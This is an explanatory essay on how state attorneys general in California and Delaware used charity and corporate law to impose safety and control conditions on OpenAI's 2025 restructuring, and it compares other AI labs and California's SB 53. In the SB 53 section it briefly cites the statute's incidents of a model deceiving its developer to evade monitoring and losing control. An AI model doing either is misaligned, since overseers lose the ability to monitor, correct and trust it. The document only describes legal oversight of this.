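# State attorneys general as overseers of AI lab safety through charity and corporate law

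## How a charity came to control OpenAI, and why state attorneys general had a say

A state attorney general is the chief law officer of an American state, and one of the office's older jobs is to supervise charities on the public's behalf. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, used that authority to set terms for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a more conventional company with ordinary stock, and either attorney general could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to in return for roughly twenty commitments (the conditions). Bonta's office recorded them in a memorandum of understanding on 27 October (the California memorandum), and Jennings's office in a Statement of No Objection the next day (the Delaware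 statement).

The conditions set by Delaware and California keep a nonprofit in control of the company and let a committee of the nonprofit's board halt the release of an AI model. The states obtained them through powers over charities that long predate computers, without passing an AI law. Delaware had a say because OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit there, and California had a say because the nonprofit keeps its charitable assets there.

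### What an attorney general does for a charity

Most of an attorney general's office does legal work for the state government. The National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do* lists duties that include advising state agencies, representing the state in court, handling criminal appeals, enforcing environmental law and, near the bottom of the list, representing the public's interest in charitable trusts.

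A nonprofit corporation can earn money, own valuable property and pay its staff reasonable salaries, but it cannot issue stock, pay dividends or pass its profits to the people who run it. Lawyers call this rule the "nondistribution constraint" (Carlson and Calder, 2018, *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*). The nonprofit must use whatever it takes in for its stated purpose, and lawyers call property under that restriction charitable assets.

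The restriction binds even the people who set the charity up. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* warns founders that a charity's assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to charitable purposes. Directors who lose interest in the work may dissolve the corporation, but they cannot take back its assets, which must pass to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes.

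In an ordinary company, shareholders can sue directors they think are enriching themselves. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help are usually too many, or too vaguely defined, to go to court. A scholarship fund's future recipients, for example, do not yet know that it will help them. The California Supreme Court relied on this problem in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). According to the California State Senate's summary of the case, the attorney general oversees charities because usually nobody else would take on the burden of a lawsuit or could properly represent the public. Carlson and Calder write that in most states only the attorney general has standing (the right to bring a particular claim in court) over matters such as misused charitable funds and self-dealing by directors.

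The practice of attorneys general overseeing charities came from England, where courts of chancery began to enforce charitable trusts in the fifteenth century. The attorney general at first brought only occasional cases but gradually became the trusts' main guardian. After independence, American courts would not enforce such trusts without a statute, until the US Supreme Court decided otherwise in 1844. Routine powers to make charities register and report came later, starting with New Hampshire in 1943.

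The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In this matter, the elected attorney general of a state with about a million people therefore represents all of humanity.

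This power is narrower than it sounds. Carlson and Calder quote a description of it as a duty to oversee the people who manage a charity's funds and to bring abuses before a court, with no right to direct the charity's day-to-day affairs. An attorney general can sue directors who betray the charity's mission but cannot, on this authority alone, order an AI lab to run a particular safety test. Requirements that specific need the charity's agreement, and attorneys general routinely negotiate such agreements. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Charities Regulation 101* describes settlements that require a nonprofit to change how it works, report periodically or accept monitoring, and the OpenAI conditions are of this kind.

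### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of any corporation have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. Directors of a charity owe it to the charity's mission and the public it serves. Carlson and Calder divide this duty into care (making informed decisions), loyalty (putting the nonprofit ahead of personal financial gain) and obedience (following the law and sticking to the mission). Delaware's Supreme Court went a little further in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), holding that people who control a charity have a "special duty" to advance its goals and protect its assets.

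Directors must act with ordinary prudence and reasonably believe that they are serving the corporation's interests. If they do, courts defer to their judgment, even when it proves wrong. A nonprofit board would probably not breach its duty by approving a dangerous AI model after a careful review, but it might well do so by approving the model with little review to please investors.

The company below OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. In California, the same term means an ordinary nonprofit charity. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only so far as this helps the stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. PBC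 directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter.

This balancing requirement is loose, and very few people can enforce it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets it by making any informed and disinterested decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to the public the benefit is meant to help, and only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. Based on OpenAI's figures at the time of its restructuring, the company was worth about $500 billion, so 2% would have been about $10 billion of stock. If a PBC is listed on a national exchange, stockholders who together hold $2 million of stock can sue.

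In July 2026, a Delaware court held that PBC directors have no duty to maximize stockholder value when they approve a change of control, the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reports. Stockholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had sued over a deal that raised two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. They argued that a committee of directors should have looked for the deal worth most to stockholders. After this ruling, a PBC's board can put its mission ahead of money with little fear of its investors. But if the board prefers the money, the PBC statute gives the public no way to object. That is why it matters a great deal whether a charity with enforceable duties controls the PBC.

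### From a research charity to a company with investors

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Its backers had committed $1 billion, but according to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised only $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts.

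Large AI models turned out to need far more computing power than donations could buy. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion to build AGI. It set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it called a "capped-profit" company, with an unusual limit on what investors could earn (OpenAI, 2019). Each investor negotiated a maximum return, which for the first round was 100 times the investment. Anything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

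The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organization's principles, took priority over their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

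On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to remove Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to dismiss him, but it could not sustain the decision when staff and investors were able to take the business elsewhere, and it is hard to see what charter wording would have changed that.

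In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Rivals were spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI argued that investors would invest in it on that scale only if they received conventional stock. Under the plan the for-profit would become a PBC and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Jennings had opened a review that October, when news of a conversion first broke, and Bonta's office was also investigating.

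A coalition of former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), the coalition argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. It asked readers to imagine a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The coalition also argued that once the charity no longer ran the AI business, the attorneys general, who supervise charities, would no longer have authority over the development of AGI.

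OpenAI had promised that its plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history and multiply what donors had given many times over. The two sides disagreed about what the charity was for. If its job was to have money and do good with it, a large block of stock was a fine exchange. But its purpose under its articles of incorporation is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and even generous grants for health care and education do not obviously do that. OpenAI's stronger argument is its need for capital, since a charity that controls a lab too poor to compete would not have much influence over AGI either. That need supports simplifying the stock, but it does not by itself explain why the nonprofit had to give up control.

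On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general's offices. The company still planned to replace the profit caps with ordinary stock and give the nonprofit a large share. Altman explained that the caps had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but made less sense now that there were many strong AI companies.

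### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. Jennings said in a statement that she did not object, and Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan, but neither state formally endorsed it.

The OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), which is the original nonprofit under a new name, controls OpenAI Group PBC (the company), which builds and sells the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation is also a shareholder. At closing, it held 26% of the stock, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), board chair Bret Taylor valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation also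 received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The attorneys general belong in the top corner, next to the Foundation, because their powers over charities apply to the Foundation and, through it, to the company.

The Foundation's control of the company (the thick line) does not depend on its 26% stake (the thin line). That stake would ordinarily make it a minority shareholder, slightly smaller than Microsoft. It controls the company because it alone holds the Class N shares, a special class of stock that carries the right to appoint directors and to veto certain changes. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (the safety committee), which can halt a release.

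In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal but a significant downgrade from the earlier structure, in which the nonprofit had management control of the business. Both judgments seem right, though how much the improvement matters depends on the conditions.

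One question is whether the conditions are enforceable, meaning that someone can compel compliance in court. Enforcement requires a plaintiff with standing, wording definite enough for a judge to apply, and an order the court could give. The 2023 episode is a reason not to assume the conditions are enforceable, because a formal power can fail when someone needs to use it.

It also matters whether the conditions are durable, meaning that they would survive changes in ownership, money, officeholders and federal law. The company may sell stock to the public and gain new shareholders. The Foundation is supposed to restrain the company, but nearly all of its $130 billion is in the company's shares. Bonta and Jennings hold elected office, and their successors may care less about an agreement they did not negotiate. Congress could displace state law on AI, which lawyers call preemption, and nobody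 wrote these agreements with a settled federal law in mind.

Attorneys general have long used the same charity powers to review sales of nonprofit hospitals to for-profit buyers. They often attached conditions to these sales, some of which have since become harder to maintain.

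## Establishing legal authority over an AI lab

An attorney general needs a law that grants authority over an AI lab before questioning the lab or bargaining with it. Bonta and Jennings both had a strong claim to authority over OpenAI's nonprofit and a much weaker one over the business it controlled.

### California's charity statute

California's main charity law is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (the Supervision Act), which starts at section 12580 of the state's Government Code. Under *Section 12581*, it applies to charitable corporations, trustees and anyone else holding property for charitable purposes, and to the professional fundraisers who work for them.

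The Supervision Act covers OpenAI's nonprofit even though it is a Delaware corporation. The California Government Code's *Uniform Supervision Of Trustees For Charitable Purposes Act* (2009) defines charitable corporations to include any similar "foreign" nonprofit, meaning one from outside the state, that does business or holds property in California for charitable purposes. OpenAI's nonprofit does both. It registered to do business in California in January 2016, a month after its founders incorporated it in Delaware, and joined the attorney general's register of charities in 2017. These dates come from the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), in which a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to protect the charity's assets.

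This test depends on where a charity works and keeps its property. OpenAI could not escape California's authority by reincorporating the nonprofit in Nevada, for example, but it might by moving its offices and assets out of the state. That is presumably one reason the California memorandum requires notice before either headquarters leaves.

A charity on the register must file regular reports, under oath, about its assets and how it manages them. Once its annual revenue reaches $2 million, excluding certain government funding, it must also publish audited accounts. These filings cover finances, so Bonta's staff could use them to learn what the Foundation's shares are worth, but not whether a new model can help someone build a weapon. Universities and hospitals are exempt from registration and reporting, so a university's AI lab would face lighter supervision than OpenAI does.

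Section 12588 gives the attorney general the power to investigate a charity's transactions and relationships to find out whether it is carrying out its stated purposes. For a food bank, this means looking at food and money. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a failed safety test is plausibly evidence about whether the charity is carrying out that purpose. This broad mission gives the attorney general's office a better argument for looking at technical safety than it would have with almost any other charity.

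The attorney general can order people to answer questions under oath and hand over books, memoranda, papers and financial records. These orders have the same force as a subpoena. Recipients get at least 14 days' notice and can ask a court to narrow or postpone the demand, but the court can also enforce it. Orders can go to the charity, its trustees or any "other person", which could include the company's executives and engineers. A written safety evaluation is surely a paper or a memorandum, but it is less clear that a statute about papers and title documents lets an attorney general demand access to an AI model and run new tests on it.

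Well before the restructuring, Bonta's office asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). The office described the request as part of an ongoing investigation.

The fines for a violation are trivial for an organization of OpenAI's size. California Government Code *§ 12591.1* sets them at up to $1,000 per act or omission, plus $100 a day until the offender corrects the problem, and up to $10,000 for someone who intends to deceive or defraud. The attorney general can also issue a cease and desist order, for example when a charity refuses to produce records or makes a materially false statement in a required report.

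Court orders are the more serious threat. A judge can issue an injunction, appoint a receiver to take charge of property, order restitution, demand a full accounting, or grant whatever other relief is appropriate to ensure the "due application of charitable funds". That phrase is broad, but it concerns funds, so a judge who would use it to freeze a sale of the Foundation's shares might still hesitate to use it to stop the release of a model.

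California Government Code *Section 12598* (2024) makes such a lawsuit easier to afford by letting the attorney general recover reasonable legal fees and expert witness costs from the defendants. However, a judge who finds the lawsuit frivolous can make the state pay the charity's costs. The attorney general's office can also suspend or revoke a charity's registration. It has ten years to sue over misused charitable property, so a future attorney general could bring a case in 2035 about a 2026 breach.

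Bonta did not use the Supervision Act's "assurance of voluntary compliance", which a person accused of violating the statute can sign and the parties then file with a court for approval. If the signer later breaks it, the attorney general can go straight to contempt proceedings. The California memorandum took effect when the two sides signed it, without a judge's approval, so the state would have to sue over a breach and win an order before it could seek contempt. OpenAI might not have agreed to an assurance, since assurances are for people accused of a violation and Bonta had not publicly accused OpenAI of one.

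### Notice before a charity gives up its assets

Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code requires a nonprofit to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the deal is part of its regular activities or the attorney general waives the requirement. The notice gives the office a chance to stop a transaction it might not otherwise have known about.

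The state's regulations close some loopholes in the notice requirement. The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* defines "substantially all" as 75% of the value of everything the charity holds, either when it gives notice or at any time in the preceding six months. The charity must give notice if the deal crosses that threshold at either book value or market value. The attorney general counts related transactions as one, so the charity cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a large transfer into several small ones. It must disclose every fact a reasonable person would consider important in deciding whether to go ahead, including any opposition it knows about or expects. If the notice is incomplete, the attorney general's office treats it as never filed.

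The rules still have a large gap for an organization like the Foundation, because the 75% test measures money rather than control. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in its 26% stake in the company, and the Class N shares, which let it choose the company's directors, may have little market value. The Foundation might therefore be able to give up control of the company without coming near the threshold. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) addresses this by contract, requiring the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

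It is also uncertain whether section 5913 applies to a Delaware charity, because it is in the part of the code written for California's own nonprofit corporations. The San Francisco Foundation and its allies thought it did, and argued that OpenAI should have given notice in 2019, when it moved its staff, its research and most of its operations into the capped-profit subsidiary. OpenAI's lawyers replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that OpenAI had announced the change publicly and reported it to the attorney general's office. The report they cited dates from November 2020, about twenty months after the announcement, so it answers the complaint only if OpenAI had no duty to give advance notice.

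The biggest weakness is that the attorney general gets only 20 days' notice. Nonprofit hospitals face a stricter rule. Section 5914 of the California Corporations Code requires a nonprofit that runs a health facility to obtain the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets to a for-profit buyer. OpenAI's lawyers correctly pointed out that this statute does not apply to an AI lab. Bonta therefore could not simply refuse, as he could have with a hospital, and had to be prepared to persuade a judge.

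### Delaware's powers and its Court of Chancery

Delaware created OpenAI's nonprofit corporation by accepting its certificate of incorporation, and the nonprofit's existence depends on Delaware law. The state therefore does not need to show that OpenAI does anything in Delaware to establish its authority.

When the Delaware Department of Justice described Jennings as the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries, it cited no particular statute. Much of her authority comes from the common law, the judge-made law that American states took over from England. Delaware also kept the English institution of a separate Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases about corporations and trusts without a jury. If Jennings believed that a nonprofit's directors were betraying its purpose, she would sue them there, and the losing side could appeal to the state's supreme court. *Oberly v. Kirby*, the case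 about the "special duty" of a charity's controllers, went through both courts after Oberly, then Delaware's attorney general, sued.

Chancery judges can block a transaction, unwind one that has closed, or make directors repay the corporation's losses. They also examine a charity's decisions more closely than an ordinary company's. In a business, approval by directors with no personal interest in a deal usually protects it from challenge. Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that this protection fails at a Delaware charity if the deal clearly threatens the charitable purpose, because the charity never had the power to make it. That argument was a danger to OpenAI's December 2024 plan. It is much harder to use against the company's daily business decisions, because few of them clearly threaten the purpose on their own.

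Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law also gives Jennings the drastic option of asking the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reminded both attorneys general of this option in *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*. The group argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had already misused its powers by letting the for-profit business run it. It wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its assets, which it put at well over $30 billion, devoted to other charitable work.

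Neither attorney general took that advice. Revoking the charter would have destroyed the only body with a legal duty to put humanity ahead of OpenAI's investors, and there was no obvious candidate among other charities to replace it as supervisor of a leading AI company. Threatening revocation has some value in a negotiation, but OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew that Jennings would be reluctant to carry it out.

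Delaware has fewer means of routinely supervising charities than California. It doesn't require charities to register with the attorney general, so the office relies more on complaints, information that charities volunteer and, as with OpenAI, press reports.

### Which state's law applies

When two states supervise one charity, courts usually decide which state's rules its directors must follow by applying the internal affairs doctrine. Under this doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal matters, such as how it adopts bylaws and what duties its directors owe it. Without the doctrine, a company with offices in ten states might face ten conflicting sets of rules about its board.

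The doctrine has an exception for cases in which another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. The San Francisco Foundation's petition relied on this exception, citing *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 decision by a California appeals court. Alexander Lidow, the former chief executive of a Delaware corporation based in California, claimed that the company forced him out for complaining about possible wrongdoing. Choosing a chief executive is normally an internal matter, but the court held that California law governed his claim because punishing someone for reporting illegal or harmful activity affects the wider public.

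The petition applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. It accepted that Delaware law governs the nonprofit's bylaws and meetings, but argued that California has the closer connection to the nonprofit's charitable assets because the nonprofit has always had its headquarters and built up those assets there.

OpenAI didn't accept this, but it barely argued the point. A footnote in its response listed three disputed matters: the scope of Bonta's authority, the "purported inapplicability" of the internal affairs doctrine, and the choice between California and Delaware law. OpenAI said these were "not profitably addressed" while it was cooperating with both attorneys general. It was keeping the objection available in case cooperation broke down.

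The California memorandum settled part of this five months later. The memorandum, which OpenAI signed, names its nonprofit as an example of the out-of-state charities that California's attorney general supervises. OpenAI also agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve disputes arising under the memorandum. But the memorandum measures the directors' duties of loyalty and care by Delaware law, and both sides reserved their rights in any other transaction or lawsuit. OpenAI could raise the objection again if a future attorney general sued over conduct that breaks none of the conditions.

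The internal affairs doctrine would probably not stop California from suing OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, because it determines which state's law a judge applies, not who may sue. The Supervision Act expressly covers out-of-state charities, and a California judge can apply Delaware law to their directors. Delaware's standard for people who control a charity is demanding, so California would lose little if the judge applied it. An objection based on the doctrine could still delay the state, which matters if the dispute is about a model that OpenAI plans to release next week.

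### Why a PBC is mostly out of reach

All of these powers apply to the nonprofit. The company that trains and sells the models is a PBC, and an attorney general has very little authority over a PBC as such. Section 12598 of the California Government Code makes the attorney general responsible for protecting the assets of "public benefit corporations", but California's meaning of that term excludes OpenAI Group PBC.

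Delaware's public benefit corporation statute lets only investors enforce the directors' balancing duty. Section 365 rules out any duty to the public, and section 367 limits lawsuits to holders of at least 2% of the shares (or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). Neither an attorney general nor someone injured by the company's product can bring this claim without owning that much stock.

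Few of the investors who qualify to sue have a reason to do so on behalf of the mission. Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote in its follow-up letter of May 2025 that no reported case had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission since Delaware created the form. The MPower stockholders who lost in July 2026 were seeking a better price.

There is a possible way around this at OpenAI. The Foundation owns far more than the 2% it needs to sue the company's directors for neglecting the mission. If it refused to sue for bad reasons, an attorney general could sue the Foundation's own directors for breaching their duty. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring closed, so they would have had to authorize a lawsuit against themselves.

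Replacing the company's directors is a simpler remedy, and the Foundation can do it at any time. Not For Private Gain concluded after the restructuring that an attorney general could, in principle, intervene if the Foundation appointed company directors who undermine the mission, or failed to remove them. But the coalition had earlier pointed out that, under the ordinary PBC rules, new directors would have the same duty to weigh stockholders' interests as the ones they replaced, and might reach the same decision. Much of the conditions' value comes from changing that duty for safety and security decisions.

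The extent of the attorney general's authority over the company also depends on what counts as a charitable asset. The petitioners believed that the intellectual property, staff and operations that the nonprofit had built up by 2019 were all charitable assets. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit had received a stake in the subsidiary in exchange for what it transferred, at a fair price based on an independent valuation. On that view, the charitable assets are now mainly shares, so an attorney general can stop the Foundation from giving those shares away or selling them too cheaply, but has no direct claim on the models.

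OpenAI has the stronger argument here if the 2019 price was fair. When a charity sells a building, it owns the money afterward, and the attorney general no longer supervises the building. The Foundation's control rights then matter more, because an attorney general who wants to influence how the company handles its models has to do it through the people who hold those rights.

Section 284 is the exception, since it allows an attorney general to seek to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation, including a PBC. But the PBC statute permits almost any informed and disinterested balance between profit and mission, so a court is unlikely to find that directors who regularly favor profit are abusing the corporation's powers.

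### How the other leading labs compare

OpenAI is unusual among the leading American labs because a charity controls it. The table shows how the main labs compared in late 2026.

| Lab | Legal form | Does a charity control it? | Who can enforce a public mission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | Yes | Attorneys general, through the Foundation; large stockholders |
| Anthropic | PBC, with a trust that elects directors | No | Large stockholders; the company and certain stockholders can enforce the trust |
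| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit company | No | Nobody |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a for-profit company | No | Nobody |
| Meta | For-profit company | No | Nobody |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the hardest case. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust somewhat resembles the Foundation, in that a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company has the right to elect a majority of its directors. But Anthropic set it up as a "purpose trust", which exists to advance a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can also rewrite those terms.

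An attorney general might argue that a trust devoted to humanity's long-term benefit is charitable in substance, whatever Anthropic calls it. If a court agreed, the trustees would come under the same kind of supervision as the Foundation's directors. A serious weakness in this argument is that the trustees' job includes seeing that Anthropic responsibly balances the public benefit with its stockholders' financial interests, and a trust that serves private investors as well as the public is not normally a charity. Nobody has tested the argument in court.

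Public benefit corporation (PBC) status can constrain an AI company very little. Elon Musk's xAI dropped its status as a Nevada PBC while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and no attorney general had to approve the change. A year later, OpenAI's letter of May 2025 still described xAI as a Nevada PBC. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026.

Google DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, including a legal form that nonprofits often use, but the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. Meta's AI work has always been part of an ordinary business. Both parent companies support charitable causes, but the charities do not control the labs, so this support gives an attorney general no basis for authority over the labs.

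An attorney general's charity powers are strongest over labs whose founders made the strongest legal commitments to the public. A lab with no such commitment faces less scrutiny, regardless of how dangerous its models are. This is a poor way to allocate safety oversight, which charity law was not designed to provide. It also gives founders of new labs a reason not to start them as charities.

### Consumer protection law

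Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can enforce it against ordinary companies without showing any connection to a charity. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a companion statute covers false advertising. Under each statute, courts can issue injunctions, order restitution and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Delaware's consumer fraud law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

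Unlike fines under the Supervision Act, these penalties can add up, because a court may count violations by the number of people the defendant misled. If a lab made a false safety claim to ten million California subscribers, the theoretical maximum at $2,500 each would be $25 billion. Judges have wide discretion and would almost certainly order much less, but the possibility gives the attorney general some leverage in settlement talks.

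Consumer law works best when a lab has made a false statement to customers or sold them something harmful. It is poorly suited to dangers that arise before a product reaches customers, such as a model that causes damage during internal testing. It is also difficult to sue a lab for deception if the lab has promised nothing about safety.

### SB 53

California tried to fill part of this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law applies regardless of a developer's corporate form, so it very likely covers all five labs in the table.

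A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the lab's internal use of its models as well as public releases. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

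Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of a critical safety incident is fairly narrow. It includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) if someone is hurt as a result. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone would not clearly qualify.

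The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million, which is 0.0002% of the value of a $500 billion company.

SB 53 nonetheless lets California's attorney general directly sue any large lab that breaks its own published safety rules, which charity law does not allow. But the lab writes those rules, so a lab that adopts a weak framework and follows it has complied. The attorney general also cannot use SB 53's penalties to order a lab to hold back a model. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can do that, and the attorney general can sue the Foundation's directors if they neglect their duty.

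## Reviewing the transaction and bargaining over it

Either attorney general could sue over OpenAI's restructuring, though neither could veto it. A lawsuit at the wrong moment might have cost OpenAI tens of billions of dollars in investment. Bonta and Jennings used that possibility to change the deal twice. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October it accepted the conditions.

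### The two reviews

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. OpenAI soon promised that independent advisers would set a fair price for the nonprofit's interest. Moelis gave Jennings a way to check that price without relying on OpenAI's figures.

Jennings wanted the safety mission to come before investors' money and the nonprofit to keep control of the business. She also wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Because she treated control and money as separate aims, OpenAI could not satisfy her by paying the nonprofit more for giving up control.

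California may have started earlier. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation lasting a year and a half, which would put its start around April 2024, months before the plan became public. Public Citizen had been writing to both attorneys general since OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023. On 6 December 2024 Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general, asked OpenAI for its restructuring plan and the value of its assets, and gave it until 8 January to answer. Bonta's office later would not tell The Markup whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

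Meta, one of OpenAI's largest competitors, also wrote to Bonta that December, urging him to stop the conversion. It warned that startups would copy OpenAI by claiming nonprofit tax status until they were ready to make money. Meta stood to gain if OpenAI had trouble raising funds, but several charities with no such interest made the same argument.

The two offices coordinated their reviews, and the agreements they signed a day apart contain largely the same commitments, often in the same words. OpenAI therefore had little chance to get easy terms from one state and use them as leverage with the other. According to the California memorandum, OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025, about two weeks before the signing. The review had already been going on for a year by then, so the short notice period in California law mattered much less than it would have for a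 previously unknown deal.

### Does the mission forbid giving up control?

The main outside critics agreed that OpenAI's December 2024 plan was unlawful, but they wanted different remedies. On 9 April 2025 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, about 60 nonprofits and labor groups led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta to sue. The formal petition obliged him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The coalition wanted a court to freeze the restructuring, order a full accounting, and move the charitable assets to charities with no ties to OpenAI.

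The San Francisco Foundation and its allies took the health care conversions of the 1990s as their model. Blue Cross of California, then a nonprofit insurer, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. The coalition argued that OpenAI's nonprofit board had shown in November 2023 that it could not control its own business, so leaving the nonprofit's assets with that board would not protect them.

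Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the lab. More than 30 people signed its April letter, including nine former OpenAI employees, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). They argued that building AGI is only a means to OpenAI's mission. The OpenAI Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. On this reading, OpenAI could fall behind its rivals and still fulfill its mission, and a board that gave up control to avoid falling behind would be acting outside its legal powers.

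OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May by quoting another sentence from the same Charter, that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. Staying there was expensive. According to OpenAI, developing GPT-3 in 2020 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as developing GPT-1 in 2018. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if companies without a charitable mission developed AGI first, the nonprofit would lose its chance to make AGI benefit everyone.

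Both readings have support in the Charter, and I would not expect a judge to settle the matter by choosing a favorite sentence.

 A more useful test is whether OpenAI had to give up control to get the money.

OpenAI's evidence that it had to remove the nonprofit to satisfy investors was weak. In a court filing quoted in Not For Private Gain, OpenAI wrote that investors wanted the right to withdraw commitments, or to get their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. The May reply similarly attributed investors' reluctance to the lack of ordinary, easy-to-understand equity. Both complaints concern the profit caps and the unusual stock, which OpenAI could fix without removing the nonprofit.

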